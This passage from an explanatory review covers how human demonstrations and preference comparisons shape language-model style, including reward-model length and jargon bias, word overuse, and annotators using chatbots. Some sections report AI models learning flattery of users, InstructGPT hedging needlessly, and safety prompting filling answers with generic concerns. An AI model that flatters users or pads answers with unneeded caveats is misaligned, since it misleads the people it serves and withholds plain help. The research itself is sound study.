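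For comparison, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated the same authors. These writers also judged pairs of excerpts without knowing the source, and never judged their own excerpts. They found the fine-tuned model's style closer to the author's in 74% of comparisons (an odds ratio of 8.16) and preferred its writing overall in 58%. For models given only instructions and 20 sample excerpts, the figure for style was about 29% (an odds ratio of 0.16).

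Fine-tuning also removed most of the models' usual mannerisms. A program that detects machine-written text flagged 97% of the excerpts from models without fine-tuning but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn one writer's style when that writer produced every target. But the style was the task in this study, so the results can't show whether style displaces content. Whole books also contain far more text than an annotator usually writes, although the imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text.

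### Marking what to change

If annotators' wording is the problem but their judgement is valuable, they could point out faults in a model's answer and let the model fix them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested this as an alternative to simple comparisons. Annotators read two answers by Llama 3.1 8B to a question about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy", and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

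The same Llama model then rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each step produced a pair of versions, with the later one treated as preferred. Annotators could add comments, but none of their sentences was used as a training target.

Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives each model's Elo score, a rating also used in chess. A higher score means a model won more often or against stronger opponents.

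| Training | Pairs or answers | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the final rewritten answers | 277 | 1377 |
| Comparisons of two original answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each step against the one before | 1,303 | 1634 |

By the usual Elo formula, the best model would beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 Elo points. The extra pairs contributed little, as a random sample of 277 steps still gave an Elo score of 1620. Highlighting added only 9% to the time annotators needed to compare two answers.

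According to the theory of comparisons, the method might work because the two versions in a pair share most of their wording. The features they share largely cancel out, so training concentrates on the change the annotator asked for. In an ordinary comparison, the answers differ in many ways, and the annotator's choice doesn't show which differences mattered.

Supervised fine-tuning on the improved answers did not help. There were only 277 of them, and the model probably learned little from their wording because it had written them itself. The improved answers became useful when training paired them with the versions the annotators had criticised.

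Annotators can still pass on their tastes through what they choose to highlight. When several annotators marked the same answers, they almost never agreed on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of varied preferences rather than error, since an annotator may not have mentioned a fault that someone else marked. Nobody checked whether each rewrite was better than the version before it.

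## What developers of chat models report

Developers of chat models have collected both demonstrations and comparisons for the same models, often in larger amounts than academic projects can afford. Their papers describe how the models improved as annotators shifted from writing responses to judging them. Because the developers were trying to improve their models rather than explain how written data affects style, they usually changed several things at once.

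### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI trained models on comparisons of summaries before it used comparisons for its InstructGPT models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with Reddit posts that their writers had summarized. They kept 123,169 posts and fine-tuned models on about 95% of the summaries. Hired annotators then made 64,832 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model and improve the fine-tuned models.

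A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was trained on comparisons, and judges preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only on the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. When the model trained on comparisons had 6.7 billion parameters, judges preferred its summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for their greater length.

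Training on comparisons can therefore make a model outperform the people who wrote its targets. But these people were Reddit users finishing a post, and nobody had told them what the judges would look for. OpenAI trained its judges on examples, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have had annotators spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which the team could not afford. Some of the advantage may come from the annotators being more careful than the Reddit users, rather than from collecting comparisons instead of written summaries.

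In about 28,000 of the comparisons, one of the two summaries was the poster's own, so judges could also reject human writing habits. A reward model can learn from these pairs to give lower scores for any trait that distinguishes the posters' writing from the models', whether or not that trait is a fault.

A reward model can also exaggerate the judges' preferences. Annotators made small edits to improve some summaries, and other people then compared the versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

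The same project found a framing effect in a widely used set of news summaries made up of highlights from the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Judges rated these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of the articles 6.23. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after an adjustment for length.

The researchers read 20 cases in which judges had strongly preferred an article's opening sentences to its highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point of the article, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. The highlights' writers had often assumed that readers had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A model trained on these highlights can learn to omit the main news and add facts that are not in the article.

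### Longer answers and chat

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Annotators gave about 6,000 demonstrations, each with the searches and a written answer, and compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to answers from a model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time.

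This is a fairer test than the Reddit summaries because the demonstrators and judges worked to very similar criteria. Nakano and colleagues also note that the system and its demonstrators wrote in similar styles, so judges could not easily tell them apart. The two results together suggest how well imitation alone would have done. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score between the demonstration-only model and the demonstrators is

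ln(0.56 / 0.44) − ln(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ −0.51

which corresponds to a win rate of about 37%. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that judges' preferences are consistent across the two tests. The best system also had 64 attempts at each question, while a demonstrator had one.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 12,725 demonstrations and on rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of about 200,000 to 1.2 million, minus any ties. Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a version trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time. The paper does not report how often they preferred the model's answers to those written by annotators.

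| Project | Human-written targets | Comparisons | Preferred to human-written text | Preferred to a demonstration-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 117,000 Reddit summaries | 64,832 | 61% (smaller model), about 70% (larger) | – |
| Nakano and colleagues | About 6,000 | About 21,500 | 56% | 68% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings | – | 73.4% |
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | – | – |

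Most InstructGPT demonstrations were very short. The median answer had 18 tokens when annotators had also written the prompt and 39 when a customer had written it. The model trained only on demonstrations may have learned to write short answers too. When models had to continue a sentence politely in one test, judges liked this model's continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken text. They did not test whether the short demonstrations were the cause.

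The developers also found that judges did not always prefer the model that best matched the writers. After one pass through the demonstrations, further training made the model worse at predicting answers it had not seen. Judges still preferred models trained for longer, so the developers made 16 passes.

InstructGPT may have learned to hedge from the way annotators judged answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. If they are right, this is a framing effect in judged data, much like the effect of the dog example on SNLI's writers. Nobody repeated the judging with different instructions to test this.

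The InstructGPT team also ran a test with new judges, similar to the tests with new writers. They divided the judges into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of new judges with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for judges in the training groups. They had evidently learned mostly preferences that the judges shared, which could be common human preferences or the result of following the same instructions.

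### The ceiling set by the best writer

Meta first discusses the quality of the demonstrations when explaining why it moved from having annotators write responses to having them judge responses. *Llama 2* reports that results improved notably when the team set aside millions of examples from other datasets and used a few thousand better ones from its own annotators. Data from different annotation companies also led to "markedly different" model performance, though the paper doesn't report how much of the difference came from style and how much from errors or missing content.

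The team then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model they had fine-tuned on such data. They found the model's answers often competitive with the human ones, and decided to have annotators spend more of their time comparing answers. They don't say how many answers were better or whether their check was blind. The model had not yet been trained on annotators' comparisons, so the result shows that imitation had already brought it to roughly the annotators' level. That is a good practical reason to stop buying demonstrations, but it doesn't explain what limits a model trained on them.

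Meta's explanation is that the model learns even the writers' poor work and cannot surpass the best of them. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had made part of this argument three years earlier. They wrote that supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to give some probability to every human answer, even the bad ones, and treats an invented fact the same as a harmless choice between synonyms.

Meta's claim that the model learns to imitate poor annotations fits the mathematics of training on written examples, in which an ideal learner reproduces the whole mixture of good and bad writing. Its evidence is a chart of reward scores for successive versions of the model, where the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear. But the training was meant to raise those scores, so they would probably have risen whether the bad answers came from careless annotators, the model's earlier training or its own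 mistakes.

The evidence for a strict ceiling is weaker. In OpenAI's tests, T5 fine-tuned on the news highlights scored 5.92 out of 7, while the highlights themselves scored 5.54 at almost the same length. OpenAI's own model, also fine-tuned on the highlights, scored only 5.40, so a model can beat the average target but doesn't always. T5 copied much more from the articles than the highlights did, which may have kept it from inventing facts. Beating the average writer is also easier than beating the best one, although the chess models in *Transcendence* did surpass the best players they learned from in some cases. Nakano and colleagues also suggest that a model trained only on demonstrations might surpass its demonstrators by being less erratic.

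Meta also did not measure whether judges vary less than writers. That would have required several people to write answers to the same prompts and several others to judge the same pairs of answers. In both the summary project and InstructGPT, annotators agreed with one another on only about 72% or 73% of comparisons. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

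Meta's use of the comparisons also complicates the case against supervised fine-tuning. Until the fourth version of the chat model, the team generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward score and fine-tuned the model on it. Every word of the chosen answer was a target, as with the demonstrations. The model kept improving, so word-by-word imitation was not itself the problem. The improvement came from better targets, which the model had written.

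This approach could also remove useful habits. The third version, which learned only from the second version's answers, became worse at rhyming lines in poems. Meta's annotators had taught rhyme directly, in demonstrations such as the couplets about the periodic table, but the new training did not ensure that each round of selection kept enough good rhymes. The team reports, without giving figures, that adding the best answers from earlier versions solved the problem.

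No experiment isolated Meta's explanation. In all four projects, the developers used comparisons to train a model that had already learned from written answers, so the results show what comparisons add to written answers, not whether they could replace them. A direct test would start with one model and one group of annotators, who would spend half their paid time writing answers and half judging them. The researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each kind of data. A third copy, trained on the written answers without the worst ones, would show how much of the gap between the first two came from poor work.

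### What people write now

In the early projects, people wrote most of the answers. According to Lambert, apart from comparing answers, people now work mainly on prompts and very difficult tasks. It is hard to learn more about the largest developers. Lambert calls the collection of comparisons one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human comparison data and the collection methods, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models was unknown.

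Recent research papers describe in more detail what people can contribute, though not how common each arrangement is. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains models to research questions online and write reports, software writes all the training tasks. It generates a set of grading criteria and then a question to fit them. People only check samples. Ten annotators inspected 100 tasks with definite answers, and five inspected 100 open-ended ones. For the open-ended tasks, they judged whether the question was clear, whether the criteria covered it well and whether the final report was correct.

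A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Typically, another language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes its score. People write some rubrics, as nine experts did for *RubricBench* (2026), which tests how well model-written rubrics match human standards.

People also correct material that models have produced. *APTER* (2026) illustrates this with four mathematics problems. An expert sees the model's answer, the rubric and the judge model's verdict on each criterion, then corrects whichever of the answer, verdict or criterion is wrong.

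A rubric could pass on its author's habits more efficiently than a comparison. When a judge who likes worked examples compares two answers, every other difference between them can also affect the choice. A rubric that lists worked examples as a criterion can reward them in every answer the model generates for that prompt.

Suppose an expert routinely makes a worked example worth 0.2 points, and answers with and without one are otherwise equally good. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula for reward training multiplies the odds of a worked example by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If 10% of the model's answers included one before training, about 45% would include one afterwards.

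Rubrics can also become training targets. In one training format in *APTER*, the model's written reasoning lists the criteria for the prompt before the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to reproduce the criteria word by word, including any phrasing an expert contributed.

Researchers don't yet know whether rubrics carry their authors' habits in practice. They could test this as Chen and colleagues tested explanations, by having several experts write rubrics for the same prompts and training a classifier to identify the author. They could then train models on each expert's rubrics and compare the models' answers. With only nine authors, as in *RubricBench*, one person's idea of a good answer could easily affect a large share of the data.

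Instructions also influence training answers written by a model. To produce safer answers, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts, then fine-tuned *Llama 2* on the answers with that sentence removed from the prompts. When the model's original answer was good, the added sentence could make it vaguer and fill it with generic concerns. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

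### Annotators who use language models

People whom developers pay to write may use a language model to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated a summarising task from earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recorded workers' keystrokes and used a classifier to detect machine-written text, and from both they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand over to a chatbot, and they caution that the figure may not apply to other tasks.

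A newer figure is similar but is based on self-reports instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform for paid online tasks, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, since some people may not admit to it. Neither figure covers the contractors who write for chat model developers. These contractors often have more training and closer supervision.

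Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These are shares of researchers, not workers, and they depend on what the researchers were able to spot. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

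The most common signs of AI use were unusually fast work and a style that sounded like AI, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 respondents. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from several workers. Only five had used detection software, which is unreliable, especially for text a person has edited. More than half removed the suspect answers, while six kept them without special treatment.

Removing answers because they sound like AI can introduce a new artefact. Some people naturally write fluent, well-organised prose, and deleting their answers makes human writing look rougher in the sample than it is. This filtering may also miss answers from workers who tell a chatbot to write casually.

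Chatbot use also changes what "annotator bias" means. Suppose 40% of annotators submit answers from the same chatbot, which opens with a bullet list 90% of the time, while the others do so 20% of the time. The share of answers that open with a list is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

and the chatbot wrote three quarters of those lists. As with framing effects, neither hiring more annotators nor using different people for the training and test data would help if the new people used the chatbot just as often.

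The older evidence about writers' habits is safer from this problem because SNLI, MultiNLI and the InstructGPT demonstrations were collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In newer datasets, a developer can't assume that text submitted by a person is in that person's style. A model trained on text reworded by a chatbot may even perform better, since *SCAR* found that human answers were more useful as training data after GPT-3.5 reworded them. But a developer who pays for a range of human writing would get less variety than the number of annotators suggests.

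Having annotators judge answers instead of writing them doesn't prevent chatbot use, because they can also ask a chatbot which answer is better. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, the researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked AI agents that run in a browser and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. They excluded the flagged labels but acknowledge that no procedure can rule out AI use completely. If annotators pass their comparisons to a chatbot, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences from data presented as human judgement.

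## Experiments on what judges prefer

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became far more common in scientific abstracts in 2023 and 2024, as scientists began to write with ChatGPT. ChatGPT may overuse these words because the people who judged answers during its training slightly preferred answers containing them. If so, new judges should have the same preference.

### Words that Llama's fine-tuned version overuses

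Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, began by looking for words that a model might have picked up from judges. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and to the fine-tuned version, Instruct, and had each write a continuation. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

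To test whether people like such words, the researchers reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Instruct write 500 versions of each. They dropped versions outside 90 to 110 words and any that contained the best-known "AI words", such as "realm". They scored each remaining version by adding up, across its words, how much more often Instruct used each word than the base model did. They then paired each abstract's highest-scoring version with its lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps.

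Technology companies often hire judges in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries where English is an official or widely used language, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each person saw 20 of the pairs. The 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions favoured the version with more of the marked words by 52.4% to 47.6%.

### How much the word experiments show

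Juzek and Ward report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and about 135 people rated each pair. A second analysis accounts for these repeated ratings, but it tests whether the average preference differs from zero rather than from one half, which is the relevant comparison. The average in that analysis is 0.524, with a standard error of about 0.016, so it is only 1.5 standard errors above one half. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

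Juzek and Ward removed 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks, which adds some uncertainty. That share is typical of online studies, and random answers would hide a real preference. But the researchers also suspect that hurried judges treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, some of the people they removed may have been the ones most like the judges whose ratings trained the models.

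Each pair also contrasted the extremes of up to 500 versions. Two ordinary answers would differ much less in these words, so the preference between them should be even weaker.

The word "nuanced" is a particular problem for the explanation. A single use added 8.3 points to a version's score, more than the richer versions' average total of 7.2, so the pairs containing it had the largest gaps. Participants chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time in those pairs, compared with 54.5% in the others. Training on judges who shared this preference would make "nuanced" rarer, but no word on the list rose more between the base version and Instruct. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. People may also have come to associate it with chatbots after Llama's judges had made their choices.

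An earlier experiment found a similar reaction to "delve". For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of 21 marked words and one with none. They recruited 201 participants in India and analysed 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the marked words overall, but not significantly. In the 15 pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the marked words about 58% of the time. In the other 15, they chose the version with the marked words about 52% of the time, which can't be distinguished from chance with so few ratings.

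The method may have biased the results against the marked words. ChatGPT had to use a random selection of them, and an abstract that makes no comparison gets worse if it has to include "surpasses". The 2025 experiment avoided this problem by choosing among versions that Instruct had written without having to include particular words.

Even a firm preference among judges would not prove that training on their choices caused Llama to overuse the words. The Instruct version differs from the base version in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward write that none of these is known to cause overuse, but the answers used in fine-tuning could contain the words, and their earlier paper lists such data among the possible causes. Comparing copies of one model saved just before and just after training on judges' choices would separate the effect of that training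 from the effect of fine-tuning.

### Length

The evidence that judges prefer longer text is stronger. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measured how much a language model, T5, could learn about which of two texts won a comparison from their difference in length alone. They measured this in bits, and one bit is enough to identify the winner when both texts are equally likely to win. Length gave 0.066 bits for pairs of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and 0.037 bits for answers in an Anthropic dataset that crowd workers had compared for helpfulness. Rules that pick the winner 65% and 61% of the time would give about the same amounts of information, respectively.

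These small numbers still matter because preferences are hard to predict. Even the full text of the Reddit pairs gave T5 only 0.117 bits, so length accounted for much of what it could learn. Rare words gave only 0.006 bits, although they mattered more in a few specialist forums, such as one for science questions. Reddit voters, at least, therefore seem unlikely to have a general preference for scholarly vocabulary.

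Average lengths can hide a preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers in the Anthropic data averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. These averages seem to cover the whole dataset, which includes harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal may win.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that judges preferred the longer answer in about 60% of a large mixture of comparisons. This figure reflects GPT-4's preferences as well as people's, because GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, the largest source in the mixture.

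Filtering can weaken the bias toward length. Zhang and colleagues removed every Reddit pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. A Mistral 7B model trained on the rest wrote answers averaging 56.6 words instead of 108.8, and its accuracy at predicting the preferred comment fell by only 0.11 points. That accuracy doesn't measure whether readers found the shorter answers as useful.

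### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Length, lists and thorough content often occur together, so a preference for one can look like a preference for another. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* separates them by changing one trait at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to add the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

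The reward models' preferences about lists were close to people's. They disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of the pairs that tested lists. In a sample of their training data, the answer with a list was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list.

For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, often choosing answers with needless technical terms or with many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. In the training data, the preferred answer contained more jargon in only 54.4% of the pairs that differed in it. Across all five traits, adding the trait had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36), so the reward models were evidently not just reproducing the judges' preferences.

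The training data may not be the only reason a reward model favours a certain style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give text from the language model they were built on higher scores than other reward models do. So when a reward model favours a style, a developer can't assume that the judges liked it.

To test flattery, the study used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people. Three chat models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing people with chat models as judges could increase flattery. But the flattering answers praised the user very openly, and people may react differently to an answer that quietly accepts a mistaken belief.

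To correct the reward models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, added the trait to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on the edited comparisons.

| Trait | Disagreement with people before (%) | Change after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | over 50 | −22.8 |
| Jargon | over 50 | −17.1 |
| Length | – | −3.4 |
| Flattery | 40.6 | +3.8 |
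| Lists | 12.6 | +4.7 |

The correction worked well for vagueness and jargon without lowering the models' scores on a standard test. It did not help with lists, probably because it taught the models to penalize them even though people often want them. With 100 pairs per trait, changes of less than five points could be due to chance.

The evidence that judges prefer a confident tone is much weaker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that judges may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong, but does not measure the effect. The same rewriting method could test this by pairing confident and hedged versions of both correct and incorrect answers. If judges preferred the confident version equally often in both cases, they would be responding to tone alone.

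### How far judges agree

Judges' individual tastes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but the tastes they share remain. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare most pairs of answers, rating one as anywhere from slightly to much better than the other. Agreement beyond chance was 0.489 out of 1, on a measure that gives large disagreements more weight.

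The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Agreement rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 once they also dropped pairs whose average was close to a tie. Part of this rise is automatic, since removing the judgements that differ must increase agreement. The cleaned data give a reward model a clearer signal, but they also contain less of any taste held by only a minority of judges.

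Many projects combine judgements in a similar way. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that standard methods assume judges share the same tastes and settle disagreements by majority vote or by combining rankings. A reward model trained on the result mostly learns what the group prefers. This fits the InstructGPT team's finding that its reward models predicted the preferences of new judges almost as well as those of the judges whose data they were trained on.

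Agreement among judges can also show how much weight a comparison deserves. With four judgements per pair, *ResponseRank* (2025) treated wide agreement as a sign of a strong preference and improved a reward model's accuracy on an outside test by 3 points. Response speed was not a useful sign. However, if all four judges share a bias toward lists, the method gives that bias more influence.

Reward models seem to learn the group's finer tastes poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened for errors and large differences in length. At least two of three trained annotators had to agree on which text was better. Four standard reward models chose that text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing.

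One reward model of a newer kind, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others of the same kind scored between 50% and 63%. Two of the standard models also have nearly identical English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error, so their average may be slightly off. Still, the results suggest that standard reward models rely heavily on errors and length, and have little basis for choosing between answers that are similar in both.

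### Scoring answers without the prompt

Hiding the prompt from a reward model is like hiding the premise from an inference classifier. Liu and colleagues point out that both answers in a comparison usually address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner from features of the answers alone. Zhang and colleagues' length test also hid the prompt, along with the text of the answers.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked a set of artificial comparisons using classifiers given only the style of each answer. None exceeded 65% accuracy, so style is not a complete shortcut, but 65% is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

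Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions over four tests. A single solution without any selection averaged 64.4%.

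| Solutions to choose from | With the question (%) | Without the question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Removing the question made little difference, but selection never added more than 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. With four solutions, removing the question halved the gain. Mathematics solutions also tend to repeat the important parts of the question. These reward models estimate whether a solution is correct, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on human taste.

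Reward models do use the question when they have one. Xu and colleagues found that changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored answers to general prompts with the wrong prompt attached, and the scores fell. A reward model can therefore detect that an answer is off topic, but it may still choose between two answers on the same topic by their length or layout.

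None of these experiments involved training a reward model on human comparisons with the prompts removed, which would be the closest counterpart to a hypothesis-only classifier. Even that test would miss biases that depend on the prompt, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, just as hypothesis-only tests missed word overlap in the judged inference pairs.

To correct the problem, Liu and colleagues added training examples that pair an answer to the prompt with a good answer to a different prompt, and they always labeled the relevant answer as better. When both answers were written for other prompts, they labeled the pair a tie, even if one answer was longer or better formatted.

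The corrected model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. The answers it chose as the best of 64 averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992. But its accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to reconstruct the meaning of the prompt from the answer, and used its errors to guide the reward model. This raised accuracy on the same standard benchmark from 83.2% to 86.8%. On its own, the second model picked the shorter and less flattering answer 87.7% of the time.

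### Why a slight taste can matter more than a common habit

Another experiment in *RRM* helps compare errors from writing with errors from judging. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in their data and to none of the rejected ones. An ideal learner trained on the preferred answers as demonstrations would open with the phrase 10% of the time.

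A reward model learns something different from the same data, because the phrase appears only in winning answers. Suppose it always favours an answer with the phrase, and 5% of a chat model's answers contain it. The chance that at least one of eight answers has the phrase is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

and for 64 answers it is about 0.96. Choosing the highest-scoring answer could therefore raise the phrase's frequency from 5% to 34% or 96%. These are upper limits, since a real reward model also responds to other differences. In the experiment, the ordinary reward model selected the phrase more often than the corrected one did.

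Judges' real tastes are much weaker than this planted rule, but optimisation can amplify them too, as in the earlier calculation for a 52.4% preference. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, reproduces a writer's habit roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the demonstrations.

A slight preference is also harder to notice in advance than a repeated phrase. A developer can find a phrase that opens 10% of demonstrations by counting. Detecting that judges prefer a trait 52.4% of the time would take about 3,400 independent judgements of pairs that differ only in that trait, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Juzek and Ward collected slightly more ratings than that, but their ratings were not independent.

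### Whether users share the judges' tastes

Judges' preference for lists or longer answers is an error only if users don't share it, and some evidence suggests they do. Length predicted Reddit votes, which come from readers rather than hired judges, better than it predicted crowd workers' choices. But Reddit readers may have wanted the extra information rather than the length itself, and the people who vote are not always the ones who asked the question.

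The defence is weaker for jargon and vagueness, because people who saw the trait in isolation often disagreed with the reward models. It is also unclear who likes the overused words. Most published criticism of "delve" comes from richer countries, while many judges work in poorer ones. Some commentators suggest the word is more common in the judges' varieties of English. Juzek and Ward checked this in 2024 using samples from many countries and found no variety where the words they had marked were especially common, but the samples were fairly small, mostly about a million words each.

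None of these studies had hired judges and actual users compare the same answers, so they can't show how often the two groups agree. A study could test this by having the people who wrote a set of prompts choose between pairs of answers, then having hired judges choose between the same pairs. Both groups would have to read the answers with similar care.

Even if users and judges agreed perfectly, optimisation could still give users more of a trait than they want. A judge sees two answers at a time and may prefer the one with a list, but a regular user sees hundreds of answers and may tire of lists.

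Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should first decide why they are asking people to judge. Judges may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of the public. In the first case, a taste the designers don't share is a mistake, even when every judge has it.

If the judges are meant to represent the public, they should be a representative sample, and we should expect them to disagree. Dropping disputed comparisons would then remove real differences of opinion. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that judges assess and choosing a suitable method for each. A developer could have experts check facts, for instance, and ask a representative sample of users about length and tone.
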